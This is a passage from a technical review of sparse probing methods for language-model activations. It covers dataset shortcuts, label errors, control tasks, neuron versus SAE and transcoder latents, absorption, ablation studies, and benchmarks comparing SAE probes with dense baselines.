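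The plain probe also revealed wrong labels. The sentences labeled acceptable that it most confidently marked as ungrammatical included "In front of them happen" and "Rub the cloth on the baby torn".

The researchers also compared the probes on only the sentences where the vote contradicts CoLA. The single latent agreed with the vote more often than a probe with 128 latents, which agreed more often than the plain probe. This is weaker evidence for the latent than it seems, because a probe can score higher on these sentences by learning CoLA's labels badly. A probe that reproduced the labels exactly would score 0%, while random guessing would score 50%. All three probes had about the same accuracy when scored against the vote on all sentences. So if the latent gains 12 points on the quarter of sentences where the vote and CoLA disagree, it must lose about 4 points on the rest.

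Wrong labels also limit the score that a correct probe can get. If 13% of the test labels are wrong, a probe that judged every sentence correctly would have an accuracy of 0.87, and a probe with a higher score would have learned some of the mistakes.

The remedy is to have people check the labels, at least in the test set. For *JCoLA* (2023), a Japanese counterpart of CoLA, annotators judged all 1,751 sentences in one part of the corpus, and the builders deleted the 380 whose labels most annotators disagreed with. But deleting these sentences makes the remaining task easier, as discarding uncertain code files does.

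### Numbers in headlines

Kantamneni and colleagues describe the Obama task as picking out headlines from the years of his administration. The best latent for this task responds to strings of numbers and has an AUC of 0.782. The best latent for the corresponding Trump task responds to dates and percentages and has an AUC of 0.812. The researchers identified both latents from their descriptions and list them as potentially spurious. They didn't test whether plain probes also rely on numbers. The plain probe has an AUC of 0.987 on the Trump task, so it probably uses other information too.

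Whether numbers are a shortcut here depends on what the task is supposed to measure. If the label records when a headline appeared, a year in the headline is real evidence, but it reveals little about how the model represents a presidency. Similarly, the best latent for recognizing questions about causes, with an AUC of 0.947, responds to questions beginning with "Why". The researchers list it as potentially spurious too, but asking "why" is nearly the same as asking for a cause.

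A builder who doesn't want numbers to count can replace all digits with a placeholder. Reporting the score separately for headlines without numbers would also help.

### Length and word-count baselines

Inspecting latents finds shortcuts after the probe has been trained. A check that takes less compute is to train a classifier on the suspected shortcut alone, such as a logistic regression whose only input is the number of tokens. This doesn't require a language model.

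Suppose a probe gets 900 of 1,000 balanced test texts right, an accuracy of 0.90. If predicting from length alone gives 0.88, length gets 120 texts wrong, and the probe could be right on as few as 20 of those or on all of them. If length alone gives 0.55, it gets 450 texts wrong, and the probe must be right on at least 350 of them. The last column of the table gives the probe's accuracy if the texts that length gets right and the texts it gets wrong each count for half, so that length would be no better than guessing.

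| Accuracy of length alone | Texts that length gets wrong | How many of these the probe gets right | Probe's accuracy with length made useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 120 | 20 to 120 | 0.58 to 0.94 |
| 0.55 | 450 | 350 to 450 | 0.89 to 0.91 |

The probe's 0.90 accuracy can't come from length with the weak length baseline. With the strong one, the probe might detect the concept very well or detect little more than length, and the overall accuracy can't distinguish these cases. Scoring the 120 texts separately would distinguish them and wouldn't require training a new probe.

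A word-count baseline works the same way, using the number of times each word occurs as its input. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used one to test dense probes that detect harmful requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data. A naive Bayes classifier, which combines the evidence from individual words or short phrases, scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%.

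Two methods can reach similar scores in different ways, so this result alone doesn't prove that the probes relied on words. Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o make the harmful requests harmless while keeping their grammar and length, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the altered requests as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased the requests, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. So the probes had mostly learned how the harmful requests in the dataset were phrased. They also reacted to individual words, labeling as harmful 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

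For some concepts, a strong word-count baseline doesn't mean the task is flawed. Sports news contains sports vocabulary, and a latent that responds to that vocabulary may well represent sport. But the task then provides little evidence of what the model adds to the words themselves. *SAE Probes Benchmark*, the page for the package of 113 tasks, mentions neither length nor word-count baselines and has no warning about the AG News tasks.

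### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Other controls address Belinkov's doubt that the probe may have learned the task by itself. The simplest is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the selection of units. The AUC on separate test texts should then average about 0.5. If it is consistently higher, information about the test labels is leaking into training, for example because the researcher used the test texts as well as the training texts to select units. The score on the training texts with shuffled labels shows how much the probe can memorize.

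Shuffling gives every example its own random label, so there is nothing to learn that would carry over to the test set. A control task uses random labels that do carry over. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the idea for part-of-speech tagging, where the probe has to label each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. If "walk" gets the tag for adjectives, it is an adjective in every sentence. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

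$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

The table shows some of Hewitt and Liang's results, in percent, for ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe and activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear probe, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear probe, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
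| Linear probe, untrained layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

On the first layer, the two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the nonlinear probe could have got most of its score by memorizing words. Reducing that probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Probes on the second layer are slightly less accurate than those on the first but more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer may do better on the real tags only because individual words are easier to recognize there.

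Researchers still use the method. For example, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns random part-of-speech tags in the same way. Most sparse-probing tasks label whole texts, so the random labels would have to be assigned to something that recurs across texts. In the tasks about people, one could give each person a random label and put different passages about that person in the training and test sets. This check matters mainly at large $k$ and for dense probes.

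### What selectivity leaves out

High selectivity does not rule out shortcuts. A probe on the AG News length latent has one weight and a constant, so it would fail on almost any set of random labels and have high selectivity, even though it measures length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in saying that high selectivity indicates that the model's representation genuinely encodes the property.

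*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects to using control tasks as a measure of the probe, because a lookup table solves them as well as any method can. The table has no learned parameters. It returns the tag that a word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. So a high score on a control task doesn't necessarily mean that the probe is complex.

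The control score depends on the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity describes the two together. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one and kept the same probes. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, random tags were easier to learn from the untrained layers, possibly because those layers still received ELMo's trained word vectors, which made the words easy to identify.

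*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. One version sends the labels in batches and retrains the probe after each batch, so later labels need fewer bits. Suppose there are 1,000 balanced labels, and each takes 1 bit until the probe has learned the task and 0.074 bits afterwards, when it gives the right answer a probability of 0.95. If the probe needs 50 examples to learn the task, the total is about 120 bits. If it needs 500, the total is about 537 bits, although the final accuracy is the same. This measure penalizes memorization, which takes many examples, but a probe that uses an easily learned shortcut, such as text length, would still get a good result.

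### Models with random weights

A randomly initialised model has the same design as the trained one, but its weights are random. Its activations still contain information about the words and their positions, even though it has learned nothing about language. If a probe does as well on these activations as on the trained model's, the probe's score on the trained model is not evidence that training produced a representation of the concept.

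This baseline would probably expose the full-stop shortcut, because a random model's activation on a full stop still differs from its activation on a space. It may be less useful when the trained model makes a shortcut easier to read. For example, a latent in the trained model might combine many informal spellings that a random model keeps separate. The score would then rise with training even if the label had little to do with informality.

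Accuracy alone can also make a trained layer look too weak. In Hewitt and Liang's table, the second layer is only 0.3 points more accurate than the untrained layers, but its selectivity is 10.8 points higher, so its accuracy probably depends less on recognizing individual words.

Another control keeps the trained model but chooses the units at random. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares probes on selected latents with probes on 20 randomly chosen active ones, using AG News and three other datasets. If random latents do nearly as well, the property is spread widely across the SAE, and a good score is little evidence about the selected latents in particular. Chanin uses SAEs with random weights as a further control, to test the benchmarks themselves. None of these controls shows whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

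### Texts the model has seen before

Most of the datasets in these suites were public before the newer models were trained, so the models' training text may include them, a problem called contamination. It matters less for probing, where the probe has to read the answer from the activations, than for an exam-style benchmark, where a model can repeat a memorized answer. Some tasks, such as recognizing basketball players by name, even require the model to have seen relevant text in training.

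The most direct problem arises if the model was trained on the texts together with their labels. Datasets are often files in which each line contains a text followed by its label. A model that memorized such a file would represent the label at the last token of the text, because the label comes next, and a last-token probe reads from that position. The probe would then score well by finding the memorized label instead of the concept.

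Contamination can also create a shortcut if only one class was in the model's training data. In the task on AI-written text, for example, the human texts may have been in the training data while the ChatGPT texts were not. A latent that responds to familiar text would then separate the classes without representing anything about AI writing. Wang and colleagues mention that researchers have used probes to detect whether a text was in a model's training data, so such a shortcut is conceivable. If both classes were equally familiar, this shortcut would disappear, but the probe might still do worse on new texts.

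Kantamneni and colleagues report no check for contamination, and nobody seems to have measured how much it changes sparse-probing scores. It probably has little effect on comparisons between two SAEs on the same model, because both use the same activations, but it could have a larger effect on comparisons between models with different training data.

One test for contamination would be to rebuild the task from texts written after the model's training ended and see whether the score drops. Some drop is likely even without contamination, because newer texts mention new people and events. A word-count baseline trained on the old texts and tested on the new ones would roughly show how much of the drop comes from the change in vocabulary.

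## How far do concepts sit in single neurons or latents?

Even on a task without shortcuts, a good score at $k=1$ doesn't show whether the selected unit represents the concept or whether the model uses that unit. Gurnee and colleagues studied both questions in 2023, and their results are still the usual starting point.

### Neurons in the Pythia models

They probed seven models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. All seven were trained on the same text in the same order, so the differences between them come mainly from size. The table gives F1 on test texts, using the best layer in each case and averaged over models and tasks.

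| How the researchers chose the neurons | 1 neuron | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference of means | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 |
| Largest weights under an L1 penalty | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 |
| At random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 |

Adding seven more neurons to a probe on one well-chosen neuron raises F1 by only 0.06 to 0.09. But random neurons also do surprisingly well. On a task with 20% positives, a single random neuron has an average F1 far above the 0.33 from always answering yes. Information about the label is often spread across a whole layer, so a middling score at $k=1$ is little evidence that a neuron is special.

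The average also hides properties that no small set of neurons captures. Sparse probes did poorly on a dataset of true and false factual statements. Accuracy kept rising until the probe had about 1,024 neurons and reached 90%. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that even this probe detected the model's confusion at an unexpected ending rather than falsehood itself.

Two-word phrases are the clearest case of concepts spread over several neurons. In the early layers of the 1-billion-parameter model, the researchers found combinations of neurons for all 21 phrases, like the three neurons for "social security" in the first section. A neuron can detect a phrase by adding two signals and subtracting a threshold. Let $u$ be 1 if the previous word is "social" and $v$ be 1 if the current word is "security". Then $\mathrm{ReLU}(u + v - 1)$ is 1 if both hold and 0 otherwise. A neuron that does this for many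 phrases needs large input weights and a strongly negative constant to suppress partial matches. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern mostly in the first quarter of the MLP layers, though they concede that something other than superposition could produce it.

If a model represented phrases along arbitrary directions, single neurons would detect them no better than random mixtures of neurons. To test this, the researchers compared the 50 best neurons in a layer with the 50 best random mixtures. The neurons scored higher, so they seem to be meaningful units, even where a concept needs several of them. Usually one to five neurons stood out for each phrase, but the rest of the top 50 still had high scores.

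In the middle layers, by contrast, single neurons seem to track the kind of text the model is processing, such as French, Go code or US patents. One neuron fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Gurnee and colleagues think such neurons help the model distinguish the meanings of a word that occurs in several contexts. The model may also dedicate a whole neuron to this information to keep it free of interference, because it applies to almost every token of a text.

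Programming languages and facts about people need fewer neurons in larger models, while parts of speech and two-word phrases need about the same number at every size. For some simple spelling features, the smallest models come closest to having one neuron per feature. A small model may have one neuron for words in capitals, for example, whereas a larger one has room for separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and emphasis in online posts. A 1-sparse probe for "all capitals" then scores lower on the larger model, even though that model represents more features.

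### Neurons against transcoders

SAEs and similar dictionaries became popular because researchers considered neurons too mixed to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on the 113 tasks with newer models, comparing neurons with the latents of transcoders. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input $h$:

$$z = g(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{m} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

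where $\hat{m}$ is the predicted output and $g$ sets most entries to zero. The hope is that a transcoder performs the same computation with units that are easier to interpret, since it has many more of them and few are active at once. The one for Gemma 3 4B has about 262,000 latents in each layer, and the MLP it imitates has 10,240 neurons. Neurons in these newer models can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so Shabalin and Piotrowski counted the two signs as separate units.

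They tested nine pairings of a model with a transcoder. Four of them are in the table, with the average AUC over the 113 tasks:

| Model | 1 neuron | 1 latent | 16 neurons | 16 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.849 | 0.919 | 0.907 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.829 | 0.921 | 0.900 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.872 | 0.802 | 0.913 | 0.882 |

Neurons score higher than latents in all nine pairings, by 0.028 to 0.070 with one unit and by 0.012 to 0.031 with 16. On Gemma 3 4B, the best neuron beat the best latent on 70 tasks, lost on 18, and came within 0.005 of it on the rest. The paper also has a second set of averages for one unit, in which neurons score lower than in the first set on every model and lead by only 0.011 on Llama 3.1 8B. The neurons' lead therefore seems real, but its size is uncertain.

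This doesn't mean that neurons are easier to interpret. The probes appear to have used the neurons' full values, while a latent is exactly zero on most texts and can't rank those texts. A latent that fires on 30% of positive texts and never on a negative one has an AUC of 0.65. A neuron whose values follow a bell curve in each class, with the two curves one standard deviation apart, has an AUC of 0.76, even though none of its values reliably identifies a positive text. Many people would still call the latent the better representation of the concept.

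A unit can have a high AUC on a phrase task without responding most strongly to that phrase. Transcoders consistently won on the phrase tasks, so Shabalin and Piotrowski built 1,500 more. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the average AUC was 0.891 with one neuron and 0.988 with one latent. With eight units, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.991 and 0.996. They then took the best single unit for each phrase and found which passage in a large web corpus activated it most. That passage contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for latents and in none for neurons. Two transcoders for Qwen 3 4B had similar AUCs on the phrases, but the passages that most activated their latents contained the phrase in 2.6% of cases for one and 21.7% for the other.

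Their other main finding is that many transcoder latents are close copies of neurons. They call a latent a neuron feature if its input and output directions both closely match those of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, 8.9% of the latents are neuron features, but they account for 63.8% of all latent activations. Neuron features are much rarer in early layers, which fits the 2023 finding that early neurons are more mixed.

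Neuron features are also the more reproducible part of a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with about 256,000 latents twice, from different random starting points. Only about 20,400 latents from one run had a close match in the other, and 62% of those were neuron features. For small changes in the input, neuron features alone predicted the MLP's response about as well as the full transcoder.

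Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that neurons are a better basis for interpretation than most researchers assume, and they doubt that dictionaries can untangle the concepts mixed within one layer. But this may be a limitation of current training methods. In some of their transcoders, many of the latents that didn't resemble neurons had barely moved from their random starting directions. Starting the latents at neuron directions raised the share whose input direction resembled a neuron's from 11% to 92%, so the overlap depends on the training method as well as the model. They also found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a latent's, but that its weaker ones mix several meanings.

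### Splitting and absorption

A low score at $k=1$ can also mislead, because a concept may be split across several of an SAE's latents, as in the earlier example where three latents each covered a third of the business items. In this pattern, called feature splitting, one latent might respond to capitalized words that start with S and another to lower-case ones. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a new type of SAE, uses a common test that counts a concept as split if adding a latent to the probe raises the F1 by more than 0.03.

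Absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied it with the task of recognizing a word's first letter. An SAE may have a latent that fires on words starting with S but fails on a few, such as "short", because a different latent encodes the first letter there. The information is still in the SAE, but in a latent that appears to represent only the word "short".

The sparsity penalty favors this. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ the direction for the word "short", where $s$ and $t$ are perpendicular and have length 1. The activation on "short" is $s + t$, and on other S-words it is $s$ plus something else.

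| Latents on "short" | Copy of the activation | L0 | Penalty (sum of values) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for $s$, one for $t$, each with value 1 | Exact | 2 | 2 |
| One for $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$, with value $\sqrt{2}$ | Exact | 1 | 1.41 |

Both solutions copy the activation perfectly, but the lower one has a smaller loss, so training favours it. The S latent then has to stay off on "short". It can do this by computing $s - t$ instead of $s$, since $s - t$ is 0 on "short" and 1 on the other S-words.

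If 15% of the S-words in a task belong to absorbed words, the S latent has a recall of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.92 even if it makes no other errors. A dense probe on the raw activations can read $s$ directly and catch every word. When absorption is spread over many words, each extra latent adds little. With five absorbed words at 3% each, the first extra latent raises the F1 from 0.919 to 0.936, which is too small a gain for the splitting test to detect. The test for absorption therefore uses a dense probe to find the letter's direction, then looks for words on which the main latents for that letter fail.

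In *A is for Absorption*, latents that seemed to track a first letter varied widely in precision and recall, and no SAE matched the dense probe. Adjusting settings such as L0 reduced absorption but didn't eliminate it. In one case, the absorbing latent affected the model's answer about the first letter while the obvious latent didn't activate, so deleting only the obvious one would have led an experimenter to the wrong conclusion. Absorption may be less of a problem for transcoders, since Shabalin and Piotrowski report that it didn't appear in theirs under ordinary training.

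### AI-text detection in BERT

Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, looked for the units that distinguish AI-written from human text in BERT, a language model from 2018. For each of six AI models, they used 7,500 texts, half written by the model and half by humans. They recorded the residual stream from all 12 layers at the marker that BERT places before the first word, which gives 9,216 coordinates per text. They call these coordinates neurons, but the coordinates are not the MLP neurons discussed above.

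They fitted an L1-penalized probe 15 times, on different subsets of the texts, and kept the coordinates that it selected at least 12 times. Any two training sets from the same five-way division share three quarters of their texts, so the selection is less stable than it sounds. This left 45 to 62 coordinates for each AI model. A probe on these alone was 86.5% to 97.2% accurate, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for a probe on all 9,216. The coordinates selected for different AI models overlap very little, so there is no single group of "AI-text neurons". Even so, coordinates chosen on some families of AI models gave 76% to 94% accuracy on a family not used in the selection.

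To test whether the selected coordinates matter, Blicharz and Grunwald used activation patching, which replaces part of one text's activation with the same part of another's. Patching values from AI texts into human texts on the same kind of subject changed the full probe's verdict to "AI" in 1.1% to 8.2% of cases, 10 to 16 times as often as patching the same number of random coordinates. Patching human values into AI texts changed 0.7% to 5.7% of verdicts. However, replacing the selected coordinates with their averages reduced accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points for five of the six AI models and by 1.06 points for the sixth.

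These results are consistent because replacing coordinates with their average values removes evidence, while patching in values from the other class adds evidence for that class. Suppose an AI text has a score of 1.5, where anything above 0 means "AI", and the selected coordinates contribute 1 and the rest 0.5. With average values, the selected coordinates contribute 0, so the score is 0.5 and the text is still classified as AI. With values from a human text, they contribute −1, so the score falls to −0.5 and the classification changes. If the other coordinates contributed 3, the text would be classified as AI in both cases.

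Blicharz and Grunwald describe their patching results as causal, but the effect they measured is on their own probe. The probe is linear, so patching a set $S$ of coordinates changes its score by exactly

$$\sum_{i \in S} w_i\,(x_i' - x_i),$$

where $x_i'$ is the value from the other text. One can compute this from the probe's weights without running BERT again. It isn't surprising that coordinates selected for predicting the label move this sum more than random ones do. Whether BERT itself uses the coordinates for anything, such as predicting a missing word, is a separate question that the experiment doesn't address.

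### Readable and used information

To find out whether a model uses a unit, one has to change the unit and measure the effect on the model's output. The simplest way is ablation, which sets the unit to zero or to its average. When Gurnee and colleagues set one context neuron to zero in the 70-million-parameter model, the loss (the model's error at predicting the next token) rose by an average of 8% on French text and barely changed on other text. This is good evidence that the small model uses the neuron for French. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the same experiment with one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

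The probes had located neurons for a person's gender, occupation and whether they are alive, but deleting single neurons barely changed the model's answers to questions about these facts. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may have worked out the fact earlier, so that these neurons only react to it, or that other neurons may carry the same information and serve as backups. A null result from deleting one neuron can't distinguish between these explanations.

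Amnesic probing deals with backups by removing a property from the whole activation. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, then removed the probe's direction $w$ from every activation $x$:

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\,w.$$

After this removal, $w \cdot x' = 0$, so that probe gives the same output for every input. A new probe may still find the property in another direction, so one repeats the step until linear probes do no better than guessing. If the model's word predictions then get much worse, the model was using the property or something else that shared those directions. Because removing any direction does some damage, one compares this result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT and found that a probe's accuracy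 on a property didn't correlate with how much the model depended on that property.

Later studies found mismatches in both directions between what a probe can read and what affects the model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. These models divide an image into patches and process each one like a token. In the middle layers, a probe could barely read the count from the patches that contain objects, yet changing those patches changed the model's answer. In the last layers, the probe could easily read the count from the same patches, but changing them had no effect. The model may by then have moved the count to the token it uses to produce its answer, leaving readable copies in the patches.

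*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) tested networks that solve Sudokus and mazes by repeatedly updating two internal states. Probes could read many properties of the puzzles from these states, but removing the probes' directions did about as much damage as removing random ones. Disabling one of the states hardly changed how many maze squares the network got right, but it reduced the share of valid paths by 32.5%. The state would therefore have seemed unimportant if only the squares had been measured.

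A dense probe can also mix information the model uses with information it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separated the two by breaking activations down into SAE latents. Some latents influenced both the probe and the model's behaviour, and deleting them changed the model's output much more often than deleting the same number of random latents. Others influenced only the probe, so deleting them changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. The probe's weights didn't distinguish the two groups.

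Another method selects neurons by their effect on the model's output instead of using labels. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) does this for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". The paper estimates each neuron's influence on the choice, keeps the most influential neurons, and sets all others to their average. About 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two, were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost fully. The number of SAE latents needed is about the same. A behaviour can therefore depend on relatively few neurons, but still on far more than a 1-sparse probe would find.

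### Units that look specific on one dataset

A task contains only a tiny sample of the text a unit may respond to. Suppose a neuron fires on every occurrence of a phrase and on 0.1% of all other tokens, and the phrase occurs once in 100,000 tokens. In a million tokens of ordinary text, the neuron fires 10 times on the phrase and about 1,000 times on other tokens, so about 99% of its firings are unrelated to the phrase. Its AUC for detecting the phrase in that text is still 0.9995. If a small probing dataset contains none of the other tokens that make the neuron fire, the neuron gets a perfect score.

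Gurnee and colleagues found several neurons whose apparent meaning changed when the researchers looked at more text. On a dataset of athletes' names, separate neurons seemed to identify players of different sports. Across general text, most of them responded to anything about their sport, and the one for ice hockey players seemed to respond to Canada. Another neuron recognized the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles made up less than half of what activated it. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negative examples to affect the score.

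A common check is to read the texts that activate a unit most, but the result also depends on the corpus. In 300 million tokens of text, one neuron in the smallest Pythia model responded to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". In 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on part of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 would think the neuron was very specific. Gurnee and colleagues also computed each neuron's average activation for each vocabulary token, which is how they recognized the sport neurons. No sample can rule out rare triggers. If a neuron also responds to something that occurs once in ten million tokens, a sample of a million tokens has a 90% chance of missing it.

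## Do autoencoder latents make better probes than raw activations?

Someone who only needs a classifier doesn't have to know what a unit means or whether the model uses it. For them, an SAE is worth running only if probes on its latents classify new texts better than probes on raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues used their 113 tasks to test this and published the results at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The two first authors, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, titled an early post on the project "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" and later added a note that their results had become much more negative.

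### Why latents might help

An SAE loses some information. If $\varepsilon$ is the part of the activation $x$ that the SAE fails to copy, and $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, then the score of a linear probe on the raw activation is

$$w \cdot x = \sum_i (w \cdot d_i)\, z_i + w \cdot b_{\text{pre}} + w \cdot \varepsilon.$$

A $k$-sparse probe on latents learns its own weights, but it can use at most $k$ terms of the sum and cannot use $\varepsilon$. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore expected probes on raw activations to perform better when training data are plentiful, balanced and correctly labelled.

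They expected latents to help in harder conditions, where a sparse probe only has to find the right latent, while a dense probe on Gemma-2-9B has to estimate 3,584 weights. For a rough calculation of how much this could matter, suppose the 3,584 coordinates vary independently within each class with a standard deviation of 1, the class means are 3 apart, and the dense probe's weights are the difference between the two classes' average training activations. Suppose also that one latent tracks the concept less precisely, with class means only 2 standard deviations apart.

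| Training texts per class | AUC of the dense probe | AUC of the one latent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| 64 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 5,000 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

The calculation favours the latent in two ways. Real activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, so a well-regularized dense probe needs far fewer texts than calculated. The last column also assumes that the researcher knows which latent to use, but with four texts per class the selection rule may well pick the wrong one.

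Kantamneni and colleagues tested four difficult conditions. They varied the number of training texts from 2 to 1,024, the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and the share of flipped labels from 0 to 50%. For the fourth condition, covariate shift, they used test texts that differ in form from the training texts.

### Adding SAE probes to a set of methods

Kantamneni and colleagues asked how much a practitioner would gain by adding SAE probes to the methods they already use. They call this a "quiver of arrows", where each method is an arrow. Comparing the test AUC of the best SAE probe and the best baseline on each task would be simpler, but a practitioner can't choose a probe by its test score.

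The quiver without SAEs has five methods, all applied to raw activations:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the main directions along which the training activations vary (PCA regression)
- a vote among the most similar training texts (nearest neighbours)
- a large collection of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones (XGBoost)
- a small neural network with one to three hidden layers

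Let $B$ be this set and $S$ the SAE probes. For any set of methods $M$, let $p^*(M)$ be the one with the highest validation AUC. The gain from adding SAE probes is

$$\Delta = \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*(B \cup S)\big) - \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*(B)\big).$$

Suppose the methods score as follows on one task:

| Method | Validation AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.90 |
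| PCA regression | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| XGBoost | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Small neural network | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| SAE probe | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Without the SAE probe, the practitioner picks logistic regression and gets a test AUC of 0.90. When the SAE probe is available, they pick it and get 0.88, so $\Delta$ is −0.02. The neural network has the highest test AUC, but the practitioner can't know that.

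The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for the Gemma 2 models. In standard conditions, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. On the other 99 tasks, the choice was the same with and without SAEs, so $\Delta$ was zero. The average change over all 113 tasks is therefore about eight times smaller than the average over the 14 tasks where the choice changed. The average loss suggests that the SAE probes' lead on the validation texts was often luck.

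Adding several SAE probes at once raises the chance that one will score well on the validation texts by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this, but when they skipped the selection step and compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, SAEs still did worse.

They repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B without the covariate shift tests and again found no benefit on average, though SAE probes did clearly better on a few tasks. They used only one SAE, with an L0 of 55. On Gemma-2-9B, SAEs with a higher L0 made better probes, while width hardly mattered, so an SAE with a higher L0 might have done better on Llama too.

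### Few texts, rare classes and wrong labels

With very few training texts, the procedure mostly chose SAE probes because of its tie-breaking rule, so this result doesn't support the hypothesis. Most methods had a perfect validation AUC on so few texts, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of SAE probes. The test AUC didn't improve on average. The procedure also chose SAE probes more often when one class was very rare, again without an average gain.

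SAE probes looked more promising when some labels were wrong. On many of these datasets, an SAE probe had the highest test AUC of all the methods. But according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, when the researchers chose the method by validation AUC instead, they could not reliably predict whether the SAE probe or the baseline would do better. They concluded that the earlier wins were probably chance. Choosing the method with the highest test score inflates results, just as choosing a layer that way does.

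Noise also makes validation much less informative, because the validation texts come from the training set and presumably have flipped labels too. If the classes are balanced and a share $\rho$ of labels is flipped at random, a probe with a true AUC of $A$ has an expected validation AUC of

$$0.5 + (1 - 2\rho)(A - 0.5).$$

With 40% of labels flipped, a probe with a true AUC of 0.95 scores about 0.59 in validation, and one with a true AUC of 0.90 scores about 0.58. This difference of 0.01 is too small to detect with 205 validation texts, because each score has a standard error of about 0.04. So an SAE probe could be better on some noisy tasks, but a practitioner with only noisy labels couldn't reliably identify it as the better choice. A small set of carefully checked validation labels would fix this, but the practitioner might also be able to use those labels to train a better baseline.

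### The shifted test sets

Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes generalized worse than the baselines under covariate shift. Latents had seemed most likely to help there, because a dense probe may rely on many small peculiarities of the training texts, while a latent for the concept itself should keep working when those peculiarities change. The eight shifted test sets included the three phrase tasks with text in another language, as well as new versions of the politician-recognition task and of QNLI, a GLUE task in which the probe judges whether a sentence answers a question.

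The "living room" task shows that a latent can fail when the language changes. One latent separated English texts containing the phrase from texts without it, with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test texts into French, the latent's AUC fell to 0.64. They then had GPT-4o translate "living room" into 15 languages. The latent was most active on the English phrase and didn't fire on the French one.

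They also tested whether the SAE probe failed because it included irrelevant latents. They had o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, use the latents' descriptions to rank them by relevance to the task, then dropped the low-ranked ones. This didn't help on the politicians. It helped on "living room" and QNLI, but the gain was small compared with the loss from the shift.

The ranking also shows that a latent's description can be a poor guide to how well it works as a probe. For "living room", o1 ranked a latent described as responding to laboratory equipment and materials last of eight, but that latent had the highest AUC on the French texts, 0.65. Either its description is wrong or the French test set has a shortcut of its own. The latents for indoor spaces and for parts of a house had AUCs of only 0.62, so none of the eight seems to represent the meaning of "living room" independently of the language.

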